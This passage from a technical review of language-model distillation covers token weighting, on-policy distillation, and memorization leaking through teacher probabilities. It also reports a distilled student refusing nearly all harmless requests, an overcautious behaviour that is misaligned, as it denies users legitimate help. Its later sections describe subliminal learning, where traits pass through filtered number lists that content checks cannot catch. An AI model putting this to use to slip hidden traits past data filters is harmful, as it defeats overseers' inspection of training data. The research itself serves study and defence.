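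The correct weight for a token is its probability under the teacher divided by its probability under the procedure that picked it. For tokens sampled from the teacher at temperature 1, that ratio is always 1, so ordinary training on the samples needs no weights. Weighting by the teacher's probability $p$ would be right if the tokens had been picked uniformly from the vocabulary. *Sparse Logit Sampling* tried uniform draws with suitable weights, and training diverged because the estimates were too noisy.

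To benefit from the revealed probabilities, the student can match them directly. Zhao and Zhu's loss is half the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the sampled token:

$$\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\log q(y_t)-\log p(y_t)\big]^2$$

This is zero only when the student's probability is right for every token it has seen. How often a token appears no longer affects the answer. This method achieves the faster rate for sampled tokens with probabilities.

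### When the student writes and the teacher scores

In on-policy distillation, the teacher also gives the probability of a sampled token, but the student samples the token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each position in the student's text, and most versions do this by minimizing the reverse KL divergence.

The version that takes the least compute uses only the token that the student wrote. The token's score is the log of the teacher's probability for it minus the log of the student's. If the student from the lunch example writes "soup", the score is $\log(0.7/0.5)=0.34$, and training makes "soup" more likely. "Rice" scores −0.41 and "noodles" −0.69, so training makes them less likely. The average score, weighted by the student's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, is −0.092, which is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. The gradient is correct on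 average but noisy.

Using more of the teacher's probabilities reduces the noise, but truncating them again introduces bias. *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (Meng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) examines a common version that keeps a few tokens and rescales both models' probabilities for those tokens so that they sum to 1. The resulting loss ignores how much probability the discarded tokens have in total, whereas the bias from stored top-$k$ probabilities pushes those tokens towards zero. If only "soup" and "rice" are kept, the loss is zero whenever the student, like the teacher, gives "soup" 3.5 times the probability of "rice", whatever the two probabilities add up to.

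The correction uses the token the student has already generated. The loss includes the exact contributions of the kept tokens. If the generated token is not among them, the loss also includes a single-token estimate of the remaining tokens' contribution. This makes the gradient correct on average with almost no extra computation.

Meng and colleagues trained two Qwen3 students on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, keeping each student's 16 most likely tokens. The table shows average accuracy over seven tests, on which the teacher averaged 47.7%.

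| Probabilities used at each position | 4B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None (before distillation) | 21.8% | 17.7% |
| The written token | 40.7% | 24.2% |
| The student's top 16, rescaled | 40.7% | 24.8% |
| The top 16 with the correction | 45.1% | 28.9% |

Without the correction, using sixteen probabilities was hardly better than using one. With it, accuracy rose by more than 4 points for both students. The researchers didn't test the full vocabulary because it required too many resources, so the experiment doesn't show how much the remaining noise reduces accuracy.

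### Scoring tokens or whole texts

Token-level and sequence-level distillation have the same gradient when the teacher generates the text, but not when the student does. Changing the student's weights then also changes which prefixes it generates, although the reverse KL divergence over whole texts still equals the sum of the divergences at each position. Token-level methods treat these prefixes as fixed and only improve the next-token probabilities. Sequence-level methods also adjust the probability of each token according to what follows it.

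Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, show that the sequence-level gradient favors tokens after which the student and teacher already agree. At each prefix, it is the same as the token-level gradient for an altered teacher:

$$\tilde p(v)\propto p(v)\,e^{-D(v)}$$

Here $D(v)$ is the reverse KL divergence between the two models' distributions over everything that comes after token $v$. Suppose the student and teacher continue identically after "rice" and "noodles" but have a divergence of 3 after "soup". The altered teacher gives "soup" a probability of 0.10, down from 0.7, and raises "rice" to 0.60. This pushes the student away from the teacher's most probable word because the student hasn't yet learned how to continue after it.

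Once the student matches the teacher at later positions, the distortion disappears, so both objectives have the same final solution, but reaching it can take very long. Strauss and colleagues analyzed a task in which the student must make $L$ correct left-or-right choices in a row. The teacher nearly always goes left, but after a wrong first step it chooses at random, as the untrained student does, so the two agree perfectly on what follows that mistake. Under sequence-level training, after one update the student almost always makes the wrong first choice, and the number of updates needed to recover grows exponentially with $L^2$. Token-level training needs a number of updates roughly proportional to $L\log L$.

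The same effect appeared in language models. A Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 6,000 requests, half of them harmful, under a teacher with 8 billion. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests. Sequence-level training led the student to refuse nearly all of the harmless requests, while token-level training moved its refusal rates towards the teacher's. Refusals are short and formulaic, so once one has begun, the two models' token probabilities differ little.

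The bias can also help. On arithmetic problems, the teacher used a calculator in 7.2% of its responses. The sequence-level student used one for nearly every problem and got almost all the answers right, outperforming the teacher. A calculator call is as predictable as a refusal. In both cases, the student became less like the teacher in its choice of response, even though it was trained to imitate the teacher.

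### Tokens that the student rarely writes

How quickly a student learns tokens to which it initially assigns low probability depends on the choice of divergence. Under forward KL, the gradient for a token's logit is the difference between the two models' probabilities for that token, so it is large whenever they are far apart. Under reverse KL, the gradient has the student's probability for the token as a factor, so it can be small even then. Suppose there are only two tokens and the teacher assigns each a probability of 0.5, while the student assigns the first one 0.001. The gradient for the first token's logit has a size of about 0.5 under forward KL and 0.007 under reverse KL.

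Strauss and colleagues tested this with programs that required Python functions released after the student model. The student learned the new names quickly with forward KL and much more slowly with reverse KL. The reverse KL loss used the teacher's full distribution, so a lack of samples did not cause the difference. An equal mixture of the two divergences did about as well as forward KL.

On mathematics problems, which the students could already partly solve, reverse KL worked as well as forward KL or better, and its advantage grew with the size of the teacher. The researchers suggest that forward KL pushes a small student to imitate reasoning it can't carry out reliably, while reverse KL strengthens valid approaches the student already uses.

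Other comparisons change several things at once. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports higher scores for forward KL than for reverse KL on student-written answers to science questions, but it computed forward KL over the top $k$ tokens and estimated reverse KL from sampled tokens. *EGAD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three established methods on instruction following, with three pairs of models and eight scores for each pair. Training on the teacher's text beat training on its token probabilities on 12 of the 24 scores and lost on the other 12. MiniLLM, an on-policy method that uses reverse KL over whole texts, beat both on all 24. The comparison doesn't show whether MiniLLM's advantage came from the divergence or from training on text the student wrote.

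### What laboratories use

Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) report describes training smaller models on a large teacher's next-token probabilities, with token-level cross-entropy as the loss. The loss is written as a sum over tokens, but the formula alone does not show whether training used the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The report adds that Gemini 1.5 also used distillation.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, then used on-policy distillation to combine more than ten of them into one student. The distillation stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage that the company had used for its previous model. The loss is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences from the specialists, computed over the full vocabulary. According to the report, estimates based on single tokens use fewer computing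 resources but have high variance and often make training unstable.

DeepSeek made using the full vocabulary feasible by storing the teachers' final hidden states and recomputing the logits during training. It also sorted the training examples by teacher, so that each processor needed to hold at most one teacher's output layer in memory at a time. Meng and colleagues had ruled out the full vocabulary on a single server with eight processors, so which method is feasible depends partly on the engineering and hardware available.

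Strauss and colleagues cite the reports on DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as evidence that developers mostly use token-level objectives for on-policy distillation. "Token-level" covers both single-token estimates and full distributions, so one can't tell from the label how much of the teacher's distribution each student received. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls DeepSeek's report unusually explicit on this point. It also notes that Hugging Face's TRL, a public training library, lets users choose between a top-$k$ and a full-vocabulary loss.

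## What full probabilities reveal that labels do not

A teacher's probabilities for one input can carry information about other inputs that the teacher has memorized. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) found that a student can use this information to answer correctly on inputs it has never seen, even when no rule connects the inputs.

In one experiment, a teacher was trained on random inputs with random labels, so it could succeed only by memorizing. A student was then given the teacher's probabilities for some of these inputs and tested on the rest. Because the labels are random, those in the first group contain no information about those in the second, so a student that sees only the original labels has to guess on the held-out inputs, however it trains.

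The test with language models used pretrained GPT-2 models as the teacher and students, each with an added output layer for 1,000 classes. The data were 6,000 strings of three random numbers, and each string was assigned a random class.

| Share of strings the student trained on | Accuracy on the other strings |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

Guessing would give 0.1%.

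A smaller experiment compared probabilities with labels directly. The students trained on 60% of a set of points on a plane, each belonging to one of 20 classes. Students that received the teacher's probabilities classified about 66% of the held-out points correctly, compared with about 6% for students that received only the class labels. Guessing would be expected to get 5% right.

### Solving for the teacher's weights

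In logistic regression with two classes, the teacher's logit for an input $x$ with $d$ features is a weighted sum, $w\cdot x$. Each probability gives the student one linear equation in the weights, and $d$ independent equations determine them all. A student that solves them agrees with the teacher on every input, including items the teacher memorized but the student never trained on.

If the teacher has memorized $n$ items and the student receives the probabilities for a share $\rho$ of them, the student has $\rho n$ equations and needs at least $d$. The teacher's capacity sets a second limit. By a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965, a large model of this kind can memorize random labels for at most about $2d$ random inputs. A student can therefore recover a fully memorized dataset when

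$$\frac{d}{\rho}\le n\le 2d$$

With 1,600 features and a student that sees 80% of the items, this range runs from 2,000 to 3,200 items. In the experiments, the student reached 99% accuracy on the held-out items when the dataset had about 2,000 items, and the teacher stopped memorizing every item at about 3,100. The range is empty if the student sees less than half the items, but the teacher's probabilities for any other inputs could supply the missing equations.

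With too few equations, the student still did somewhat better than chance. Gradient descent builds the teacher's weights by adding up multiples of its training inputs, so each memorized item slightly changes the logits of the others.

Networks with one hidden layer showed the same effect, and in some settings the students reached 100% on the held-out items. In one case, accuracy on the training and held-out items jumped to 100% at the same time, partway through training. Behrens and Zdeborová interpret this to mean that the student was at first memorizing the individual probabilities and then learned the function that had produced them. They found no setting in which a GPT-2 student recovered its teacher completely.

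### Temperature and deleted probabilities

These results depend strongly on temperature, which was 20 in the GPT-2 experiment. A teacher that has memorized its data is nearly certain of every answer, so the other classes affect the student's training only at a high temperature, as in Hinton and colleagues' example with digits. At a much higher temperature, the differences between all the probabilities nearly disappear.

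Using networks with 100 classes, Behrens and Zdeborová set the smallest 1, 10 or 50 probabilities for each input to zero. In settings where the student would otherwise have recovered the whole teacher, zeroing just one probability per input sharply reduced its accuracy. They suggest that storing only the top $k$ probabilities may therefore prevent this kind of leak. But replacing a probability with zero also biases the student's target, as top-$k$ storage does, so the test does not show how much of the drop came from missing information alone.

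Another test removed all the training items of one class but kept that class's probabilities in the labels of the other items. The student still classified held-out items of the missing class well. The reverse test kept the items but set the class's probability to zero in all the other items' labels, and accuracy on that class collapsed. The student had learned about the class mainly from the probability the teacher gave it on inputs from other classes.

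### What random draws could recover

In these experiments, the students given only labels received the original labels, not random draws from the teacher. The teacher had memorized the original labels, so they were also its most likely outputs. A random draw is made from probabilities that depend on everything the teacher memorized, including the held-out items.

By the expected-gradient identity, a student trained on labels freshly sampled from the teacher moves, on average, in the same direction as one trained on the full probabilities. In the logistic case, the teacher's weights are still the best solution once the inputs supply $d$ independent equations. Repeated sampling could in principle also recover the held-out labels.

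Estimating the teacher's log-odds accurately from sampled labels could take a very large number of draws. If the teacher gives one of two classes a probability of 0.8, the log-odds are 1.39. The standard error of an estimate is 0.25 with 100 draws and 0.025 with 10,000. When the student has barely enough equations, solving them greatly magnifies these errors.

Suppose there are 1,000 classes and the temperature is high enough to give each a probability near 0.001. Estimating one of those probabilities to within about 10% takes 100,000 draws per input, or 120 million for the 1,200 strings in the smallest GPT-2 training set. A student that combines evidence across strings might need fewer. Draws at a temperature of 1 would be much less useful, because a teacher that gives the memorized label a probability near 1 returns it almost every time.

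### A token missing from the training loss

Within a single distribution, the probabilities of some tokens can also carry information about others. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) fine-tuned a Pythia model with 410 million parameters until it strongly favored one token, such as "seven". Madl then trained a student from the same base model to match this teacher's probabilities after prompts of random tokens, but excluded "seven" from the loss, so the student never had a target for it.

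The student learned to favor the token anyway. On neutral prompts outside the training data, its probability for the excluded token rose from about 0.00007 to an average of 0.51 over five runs. For the names of ten commercial brands, the average was 0.40 (range 0.09 to 0.75), about 2,500 times the starting probability.

The output matrix $U$ turns the final hidden state into logits. Each token has its own row in $U$, and tokens with related uses tend to have similar rows, so a change in the hidden state that raises one token's logit also raises the logits of related tokens.

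A small example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose every row has length 1, and the rows for four neighbors of "seven" each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the row for "seven". (Cosine similarity is 1 for rows that point the same way and 0 for rows at right angles.) Apart from what they share with "seven", the neighbors' rows are at right angles to each other. The teacher's hidden state moves one unit along the row for "seven", which raises the logit of "seven" by 1 and those of its neighbors by 0.6. The student has to match only the neighbors' logits. The smallest change in its hidden state that raises all four by 0.6 also raises the logit of "seven" by 0.69. With twenty such neighbors, the logit of "seven" rises by 0.92.

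Several tests support this explanation. Excluding the nearest neighbors from the loss as well as the token itself reduced the effect:

| Neighbors also excluded | Student's probability for the token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

Excluding the same numbers of unrelated tokens of similar frequency made no difference. In another test, Madl removed everything that the token's row in the trained student shared with its neighbors' rows. The token's probability fell below 0.001, while an equally large edit in random directions had no effect.

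Madl also produced the effect without a teacher that favored the token. A student learned from the base model's own probabilities, with an extra 0.4 of probability spread over the token's neighbors. The token was again left out of the loss, yet the student's probability for it rose to 0.13. That probability barely changed when the extra 0.4 went to unrelated tokens instead.

### The same effect from single tokens

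The main experiment used the teacher's full probabilities, but the effect also appeared without them. When the student received one random token per position, drawn from the teacher's distribution with the excluded token removed, its probability for the excluded token reached 0.54, compared with 0.52 with full probabilities. In a separate comparison, the student received only the teacher's most likely remaining token and reached 0.51, compared with 0.55 with full probabilities. The excluded token's neighbors are among the teacher's most likely tokens, so a single label is often enough to identify one.

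The training data therefore still contained signs of the trait, whereas filtered number sequences are meant to contain none. The words "eight", "nine" and "six" were visibly more common than usual in the labels. The experiment shows that deleting a word does not remove a preference for it, but this is a weaker result than a student learning a trait from unrelated text.

The effect was also smaller under more realistic conditions. With coherent text sampled from the base model instead of random tokens, the student's probability for the excluded token reached 0.23. Madl also trained a teacher to favor a digit and distilled it on number sequences, with that digit excluded. The student's probability for the digit rose about 110-fold, but only to 0.017. For names made of several tokens, only the first token became more likely. Storing the student's weights in a 16-bit format throughout training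 cut the effect from 0.51 to 0.04, because that format is too coarse to record many of the small updates.

### Why a shared starting point is unnecessary

Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model, but the masked-token effect does not. Madl repeated the experiment with a student built from RedPajama-INCITE, a 3-billion-parameter model that another group had trained on different data. It shared only its tokenizer with Pythia. The student gave the excluded token an average probability of 0.58 over twelve tokens, compared with 0.53 for students that started from the teacher's base model.

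Two separately trained models have different numbers in their output matrices, but "seven" and "eight" have similar rows within each model because both models learned from similar text, where the two words appear in similar places. For the tokens Madl tested, two separately trained Pythia models shared about 32 of each token's 40 nearest neighbors on average, and the overlap between Pythia and RedPajama was similar. When a student raises its probabilities for the teacher's favored neighbors, its own output matrix also raises the missing token's probability, even if the student's hidden states don't resemble the teacher's.

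### Memorized passages

Borkar and colleagues found that a student trained on its teacher's full probabilities memorized fewer difficult passages than one trained on the teacher's greedy output, in contrast to the results with random labels. They counted a passage as difficult if their 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher had memorized it but a model of the student's size, trained on the same texts, had not. Of the 1,955 difficult passages, the student trained on greedy output memorized 50, or 2.6%, and the student trained on full probabilities memorized 18, or 0.9%. The paper gives the difference as a factor of 2.7.

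The counts are small and come from one pair of model sizes and one dataset. Both students also memorized mostly easy passages. The teacher and the ordinary model of the student's size had both memorized about 96% of the passages that the full-distribution student memorized, and about 90% of those that the other student memorized.

Unlike the held-out strings in the GPT-2 experiment, these passages were in the students' training data. The student that received full distributions trained on the original texts. The other trained on the teacher's greedy continuations, which repeat a memorized passage word for word, so both students had seen the 50 tokens they later had to reproduce. The comparison therefore measures how strongly each kind of label pushes a student to repeat text from its training data, and gives little evidence of what the labels reveal about other text.

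One-hot labels push the student towards complete confidence in the labelled token, even when nothing else it has learned makes that token likely. A student trained on full probabilities should also become confident where its teacher is confident, but one too small to match the teacher everywhere can learn a flatter distribution.

Borkar and colleagues found evidence for this in 696 passages that the teacher and the ordinary small model had memorized but the full-distribution student had not. On these passages, the ordinary model gave the correct text a high probability even though its predictions were more spread out than the teacher's. The full-distribution student was also uncertain, but gave the correct text a low probability. Borkar and colleagues did not report the same analysis for the student trained on greedy output, so its 50 difficult passages may have another explanation.

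The test for memorization magnifies small differences in confidence, because the student has to rank the right token first 50 times in a row. If it had a 98% chance of doing so at each position, independently of the others, it would reproduce 36% of passages, compared with 8% if the chance were 95%.

The full-distribution student trained at a temperature of 2, and raising the temperature above that reduced memorization, the opposite of its effect in the random-label experiments. The student's size may explain the difference. A GPT-2 student with the same architecture as its teacher can fit both small and large probabilities. The Pythia student had about an eighth of its teacher's parameters, and a higher temperature makes such a student use more of its limited capacity to fit unlikely tokens.

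### Student size and the choice of text

Results from other models also suggest that size matters. Singh (2025), in *From Teacher to Student*, fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 10,000 instructions and responses, then distilled it into three smaller models. The table shows how many of the original responses each student reproduced exactly.

| Student's parameters | Trained on full distributions | Trained on beam-search output |
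|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 47.2% | 31.5% |
| 360 million | 14.0% | 13.4% |
| 120 million | 10.0% | 12.9% |

Full distributions led to much more memorization in the largest student and slightly less in the smallest, as one would expect if a large student can match its teacher's confident predictions and a small one can't. However, the training text also differed. The students given full distributions were trained on the original responses, with a loss that also included the original next tokens. The others were trained on the teacher's responses, and the teacher reproduced only 65% of the originals. Singh also counted everything the students memorized, including passages that a model of the same size would have memorized without a teacher.

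Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found that a teacher's most likely outputs can pass on a lot of memorized text. They trained translation models for five language pairs, using each teacher's greedy output to train a smaller student. The students reproduced translations from the original corpus 3.4% more often than same-size models trained directly on that corpus, even though the teacher's output contained only 18.4% of the original translations.

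Of the translations the students reproduced, they could produce some in full after seeing at most three quarters of the source sentence. That share was 57% higher than for the directly trained models. Dankers and Raunak did not train students on full distributions, so their results do not show which kind of label passes on more memorization. Their results also differ from those of Borkar and colleagues, whose students memorized less than a model of the same size trained on the original text.

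Richer labels therefore don't guarantee that a student inherits more from its teacher. The labels limit what a student can learn about its teacher, but how much it does learn also depends on its size, training text and training method. Full probabilities let the GPT-2 students answer questions that none of the original labels could have helped them with, but the same kind of signal did little to train the Pythia student to repeat a passage that it predicted poorly.

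None of these comparisons of memorized text used random samples from the teacher, and sampling would change the training data considerably. If a teacher gives each token of a memorized 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding will reproduce the passage every time, while random sampling at a temperature of 1 will reproduce it about once in 200 attempts.

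## Why a trait surviving in filtered samples was unexpected

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues first reported that a language model (the student) can pick up a preference for an animal from lists of numbers written by another model (the teacher). They called this subliminal learning. The effect was unexpected because the lists are filtered random samples from the teacher, and they contain neither its probabilities nor any mention of animals. The simple argument that no preference should transfer is partly correct, but it leaves out the effect of filtering on probabilities and the effect of starting the teacher and student from the same weights.

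### The experiment

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* largely follows the original procedure. The teacher is a chat model with instructions to love cats, think about them all the time and let this show in its answers. These instructions are in a system prompt, which precedes every request. The researchers ask the teacher to continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more random three-digit numbers. They discard replies that contain anything but numbers and separators, and collect 10,000 that pass.

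The student starts as a copy of the same chat model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, without the instructions about cats, and trains on the lists. It then answers 50 differently worded questions about its favorite animal, 100 times each. The researchers generated six datasets for each animal, and the table shows how often the answers named that animal.

| Animal | Before training on numbers | After |
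|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 39.0% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 21.4% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 50.4% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 71.9% |

Each figure in the last column is the best result from several LoRA settings, so typical results are weaker. No setting had an effect for dolphins.

An independent replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), used a stricter comparison. Each teacher wrote 30,000 replies at a temperature of 1, and the researchers kept 10,000 that passed the filter. A control group of students trained on numbers from the same model without the trait. When the trait was admiration for Donald Trump, Qwen students named Trump in about 78% of their answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control group. But when the trait was a love of elephants, dogs or tigers, students named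 that animal less often than the control group did. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral.

The teacher can also acquire its trait through training. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned teachers on 90 questions and answers that favored owls. Students trained only on the teachers' digits and punctuation mentioned owls in 100 of 180 answers, compared with none of the original model's 300. Each student then wrote the numbers used to train the next, which always started as a fresh copy of the original model. After ten rounds, 38 of 180 answers still mentioned owls. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because unusually many of their replies passed the filter, so these rates don't describe an average teacher.

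### The case for expecting no transfer

The student can learn about the teacher only from the teacher's replies. Each position in a reply contains one sampled token, which gives very little information about the probabilities it was sampled from. The filter removes every reply that mentions cats. Only digits remain, and the next digit in a random list is unrelated to cats. We would therefore expect the student to learn only to write lists of numbers.

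Blank and colleagues say the central mystery of subliminal learning is how meaningless data can transmit a meaningful trait. To check for hidden references, they followed the usual filter with a second model that rejected lists with any association with cats, such as the number 9 (for nine lives) or the sequence 99, 97, 116 (the computer codes for the letters of "cat"). Students trained on the remaining lists still acquired the preference for cats.

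### One draw per position

Ten thousand lists are far too few to estimate the teacher's probabilities after every prefix. But the student starts as a copy of the teacher without the trait, so the lists only have to show how the teacher differs from it. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.0012 and 0.0010, about 300,000 tokens were enough to tell them apart. Ten thousand lists of up to ten three-digit numbers can contain that many digits.

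Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell lists written by a teacher with a trait from lists written by a teacher without it. Given one list of each kind, it would score the list from the teacher with the trait higher 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the two kinds are not meaningfully separable. That is true of single lists, but the student trains on 10,000, and a small difference is easier to detect across many lists. If the 53% is not a chance result, and the scores for each kind of list follow bell curves of equal width, then averaging the scores of 1,000 lists from the same teacher would identify that teacher correctly about 95% of the time.

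Unlike the classifier, the student has no labeled examples from both teachers, so it may not use all of this evidence.

Van der Weijden and colleagues also expected shorter numbers to weaken the effect, because they leave less room for a signal. Instead, for every animal except the panda, the effect grew as the numbers were shortened from three digits to two and then to one. They suggest that a smaller set of possible answers concentrates the signal in fewer tokens.

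### What the filter leaves behind

Let $P_1(x)$ be the probability that a teacher with the trait writes the reply $x$, and $P_0(x)$ the probability that the same teacher without the trait does. Let $A$ be the set of replies that pass the filter. Filtering deletes all other replies and rescales the rest, so for any reply that passes,

$$\frac{P_1(x\mid A)}{P_0(x\mid A)}=\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}\cdot\frac{P_0(A)}{P_1(A)}$$

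The last factor depends only on how often each teacher's replies pass the filter, so it is the same for every $x$. If one list was twice as strong evidence for the trait as another before filtering, it still is afterwards.

Here is an invented example with only three possible replies. The ratio is the probability with the trait divided by the probability without it.

| Reply | With trait | Without | Ratio | With trait, filtered | Without, filtered | Ratio, filtered |
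|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.20 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| 412 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 733 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Before filtering, a single "cat" would prove that the teacher had the trait. After filtering, each reply from that teacher provides only 0.02 nats of evidence on average, but 500 replies provide about 10 nats, which multiplies the odds that the teacher has the trait by more than 20,000. The filter removes the evidence that a person would notice but leaves the statistical evidence in the numbers. Blank and colleagues' second filter has the same limitation because it also judges lists by their content.

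A content filter removes all the evidence only if the ratio is the same for every reply that passes, meaning the trait didn't change the teacher's relative preferences among those replies. Someone who knew both distributions could restore the even split by discarding a third of the 412s from the teacher with the trait. A check for words or suspicious numbers doesn't use those distributions.

Filtering can still prevent transfer by leaving too little text. Vo and colleagues report that the filter in the original experiment removed 23% to 38% of the number data. They trained eight owl teachers of their own that differed only in random seed. All eight mentioned owls in every answer about animals, but the share of their number replies that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. One teacher answered the number requests mostly in words, so few of its replies survived, and its student did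 not pick up the trait.

### Numbers without meaning

A human reader sees no connection between a list of numbers and cats. But a language model such as the student uses many of the same weights to choose numbers and to answer questions about animals. A change that makes "cat" more likely in one context can therefore slightly change the probabilities of digits in another, and the changes in the digits need not mean anything.

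The effect is not specific to numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues replaced the number lists with chess moves and found a similar but generally weaker effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences also transferred through eight new fine-tuning tasks.

Shared weights explain how a teacher's trait could affect the numbers it generates, but not why a student that learns to reproduce that effect also acquires the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* points out that the natural way for the student to fit the numbers would be to memorize the teacher's distribution of digits.

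### A small step from a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains how a trait can survive filtering. If the student starts with the weights the teacher had before acquiring the trait, a sufficiently small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher.

The reason is easiest to see at one position in a text. Training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$, which changed the logit of each token $i$ by $d_i$. The student still has the original probabilities $q_i$. Its logits should move in proportion to $p_i-q_i$, the difference between the teacher's probabilities and its own. For small changes, the softmax function gives

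$$p_i-q_i\approx q_i(d_i-\bar d),\qquad \bar d=\sum_j q_j d_j$$

Gradient descent turns this into a step in the student's weights. The product of that step with $\Delta$ measures how far the student moves in the teacher's direction. With a learning rate of $\eta$, it is

$$\Delta\cdot\text{step}\approx\eta\sum_i(p_i-q_i)\,d_i\approx\eta\sum_i q_i(d_i-\bar d)^2$$

The right-hand side is a variance, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's training changed all the logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Madl derives the student's first step using the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$, which is also the covariance matrix of a sampled token.

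If the teacher acquired its trait through a small step of gradient descent, $\Delta$ points in a direction that strengthens the trait. Moving the student in that direction strengthens the trait in the student too, even if the text is about something else.

The theorem gives the direction of the step but not its size. Suppose a model has only one weight, and raising it by 1 raises the logit of "cat" by 1 after a question about animals and the logit of "7" by 0.1 after a list of numbers. If training raised the teacher's weight by 1, a student can match the teacher's numbers only by raising its own weight by 1, so it acquires the whole preference for cats.

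Suppose there is also a second weight that affects only "7", raising its logit by 1 for each unit. Gradient descent mostly changes this weight, because it has ten times as much influence on the numbers as the shared weight. The student then matches the teacher's numbers when the shared weight has risen by only 0.01. The student has moved towards the teacher, as the theorem requires, but the change in its answers about cats is too small to notice.

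### Samples, filtered samples and greedy outputs

The theorem's derivation uses the teacher's full distribution. By the expected-gradient identity, random samples at temperature 1 give the same gradient step on average, so the theorem also holds on average for them, though not for every sample.

With filtered samples, the filter itself also changes what the student learns. A student trained on well-formed lists learns to write well-formed lists, whatever the teacher's trait. The useful comparison is therefore with a control student trained on filtered replies from the original model. To first order, the student of the teacher with the trait moves further in the teacher's direction than the control student does, by

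$$\eta\,\mathrm{Var}_{x\sim P_0(\cdot\mid A)}\!\left[\log\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}\right]$$

This is also a variance, but over whole replies that pass the filter. It is zero only if all these replies have the same ratio, which is also the only case where the filter removes all the statistical evidence. If any evidence remains, the average step points at least partly towards the teacher.

Greedy outputs do not guarantee that training moves a model toward the teacher. Suppose the original model gives the digits "4", "7" and "9" probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the teacher with the trait gives them 0.48, 0.33 and 0.19. Training the original model on the teacher's random samples makes "7" more likely and "4" less likely on average, as the trait did. The greedy output is "4" from both models, and training on it makes "4" more likely and "7" less likely, the opposite of the trait's effect.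 Greedy text reveals the trait only at positions where the trait changes the teacher's top choice.

The trait can still transfer under greedy sampling, where the teacher always writes its most likely digit. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that the preference for cats transferred best this way, while the preference for eagles transferred best at higher temperatures. The theorem neither predicts nor rules out the result for cats.

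The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to the best-known version of the experiment. A teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so $\Delta$ is zero. The argument then applies only if some small change in the weights would have the same effect as the prompt. This is plausible, since Blank and colleagues reproduced much of a prompt's effect by adding a single vector to the model's activations.

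### From one step to hundreds

The theorem covers one small step, but fine-tuning on 10,000 lists took van der Weijden and colleagues about 450 steps. After the first step, the student is no longer at the shared starting point, and later steps could in principle move it away from the teacher.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied a small image classifier with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher, saw only images of random noise and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

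At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that improved the imitation with the direction that would have improved digit recognition. The cosine similarity was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, so the two directions were almost at right angles. They then repeated the training, removing the part of each update that also improved digit recognition. The student's digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10%, but it matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before. In this set-up, a very slight alignment was enough to pass on the trait because it persisted throughout training. However, the student was trained on the teacher's exact outputs, which have no sampling noise.

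A shared starting point does not always produce a visible effect, even when the student is trained on the teacher's exact outputs. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing. The students started from the version of the teacher without this fault and learned to match the teacher's outputs for handwritten digits only. A small, fully connected network showed the confusion at 41% of the teacher's rate, and a simulated quantum circuit at 95%. Two convolutional networks, which are designed for images, acquired essentially none. Zhang and Chen attribute the differences to how much of the change in the teacher affects the outputs used to train the student. In a separate experiment like Kitkana and Arora's, they found that transfer also weakened once the teacher had moved far from the shared starting point.

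### Different base models

If the theorem were the whole explanation, we would have no reason to expect transfer between models with unrelated weights. The original experiments seemed to confirm this, because transfer occurred only when the teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched behavior.

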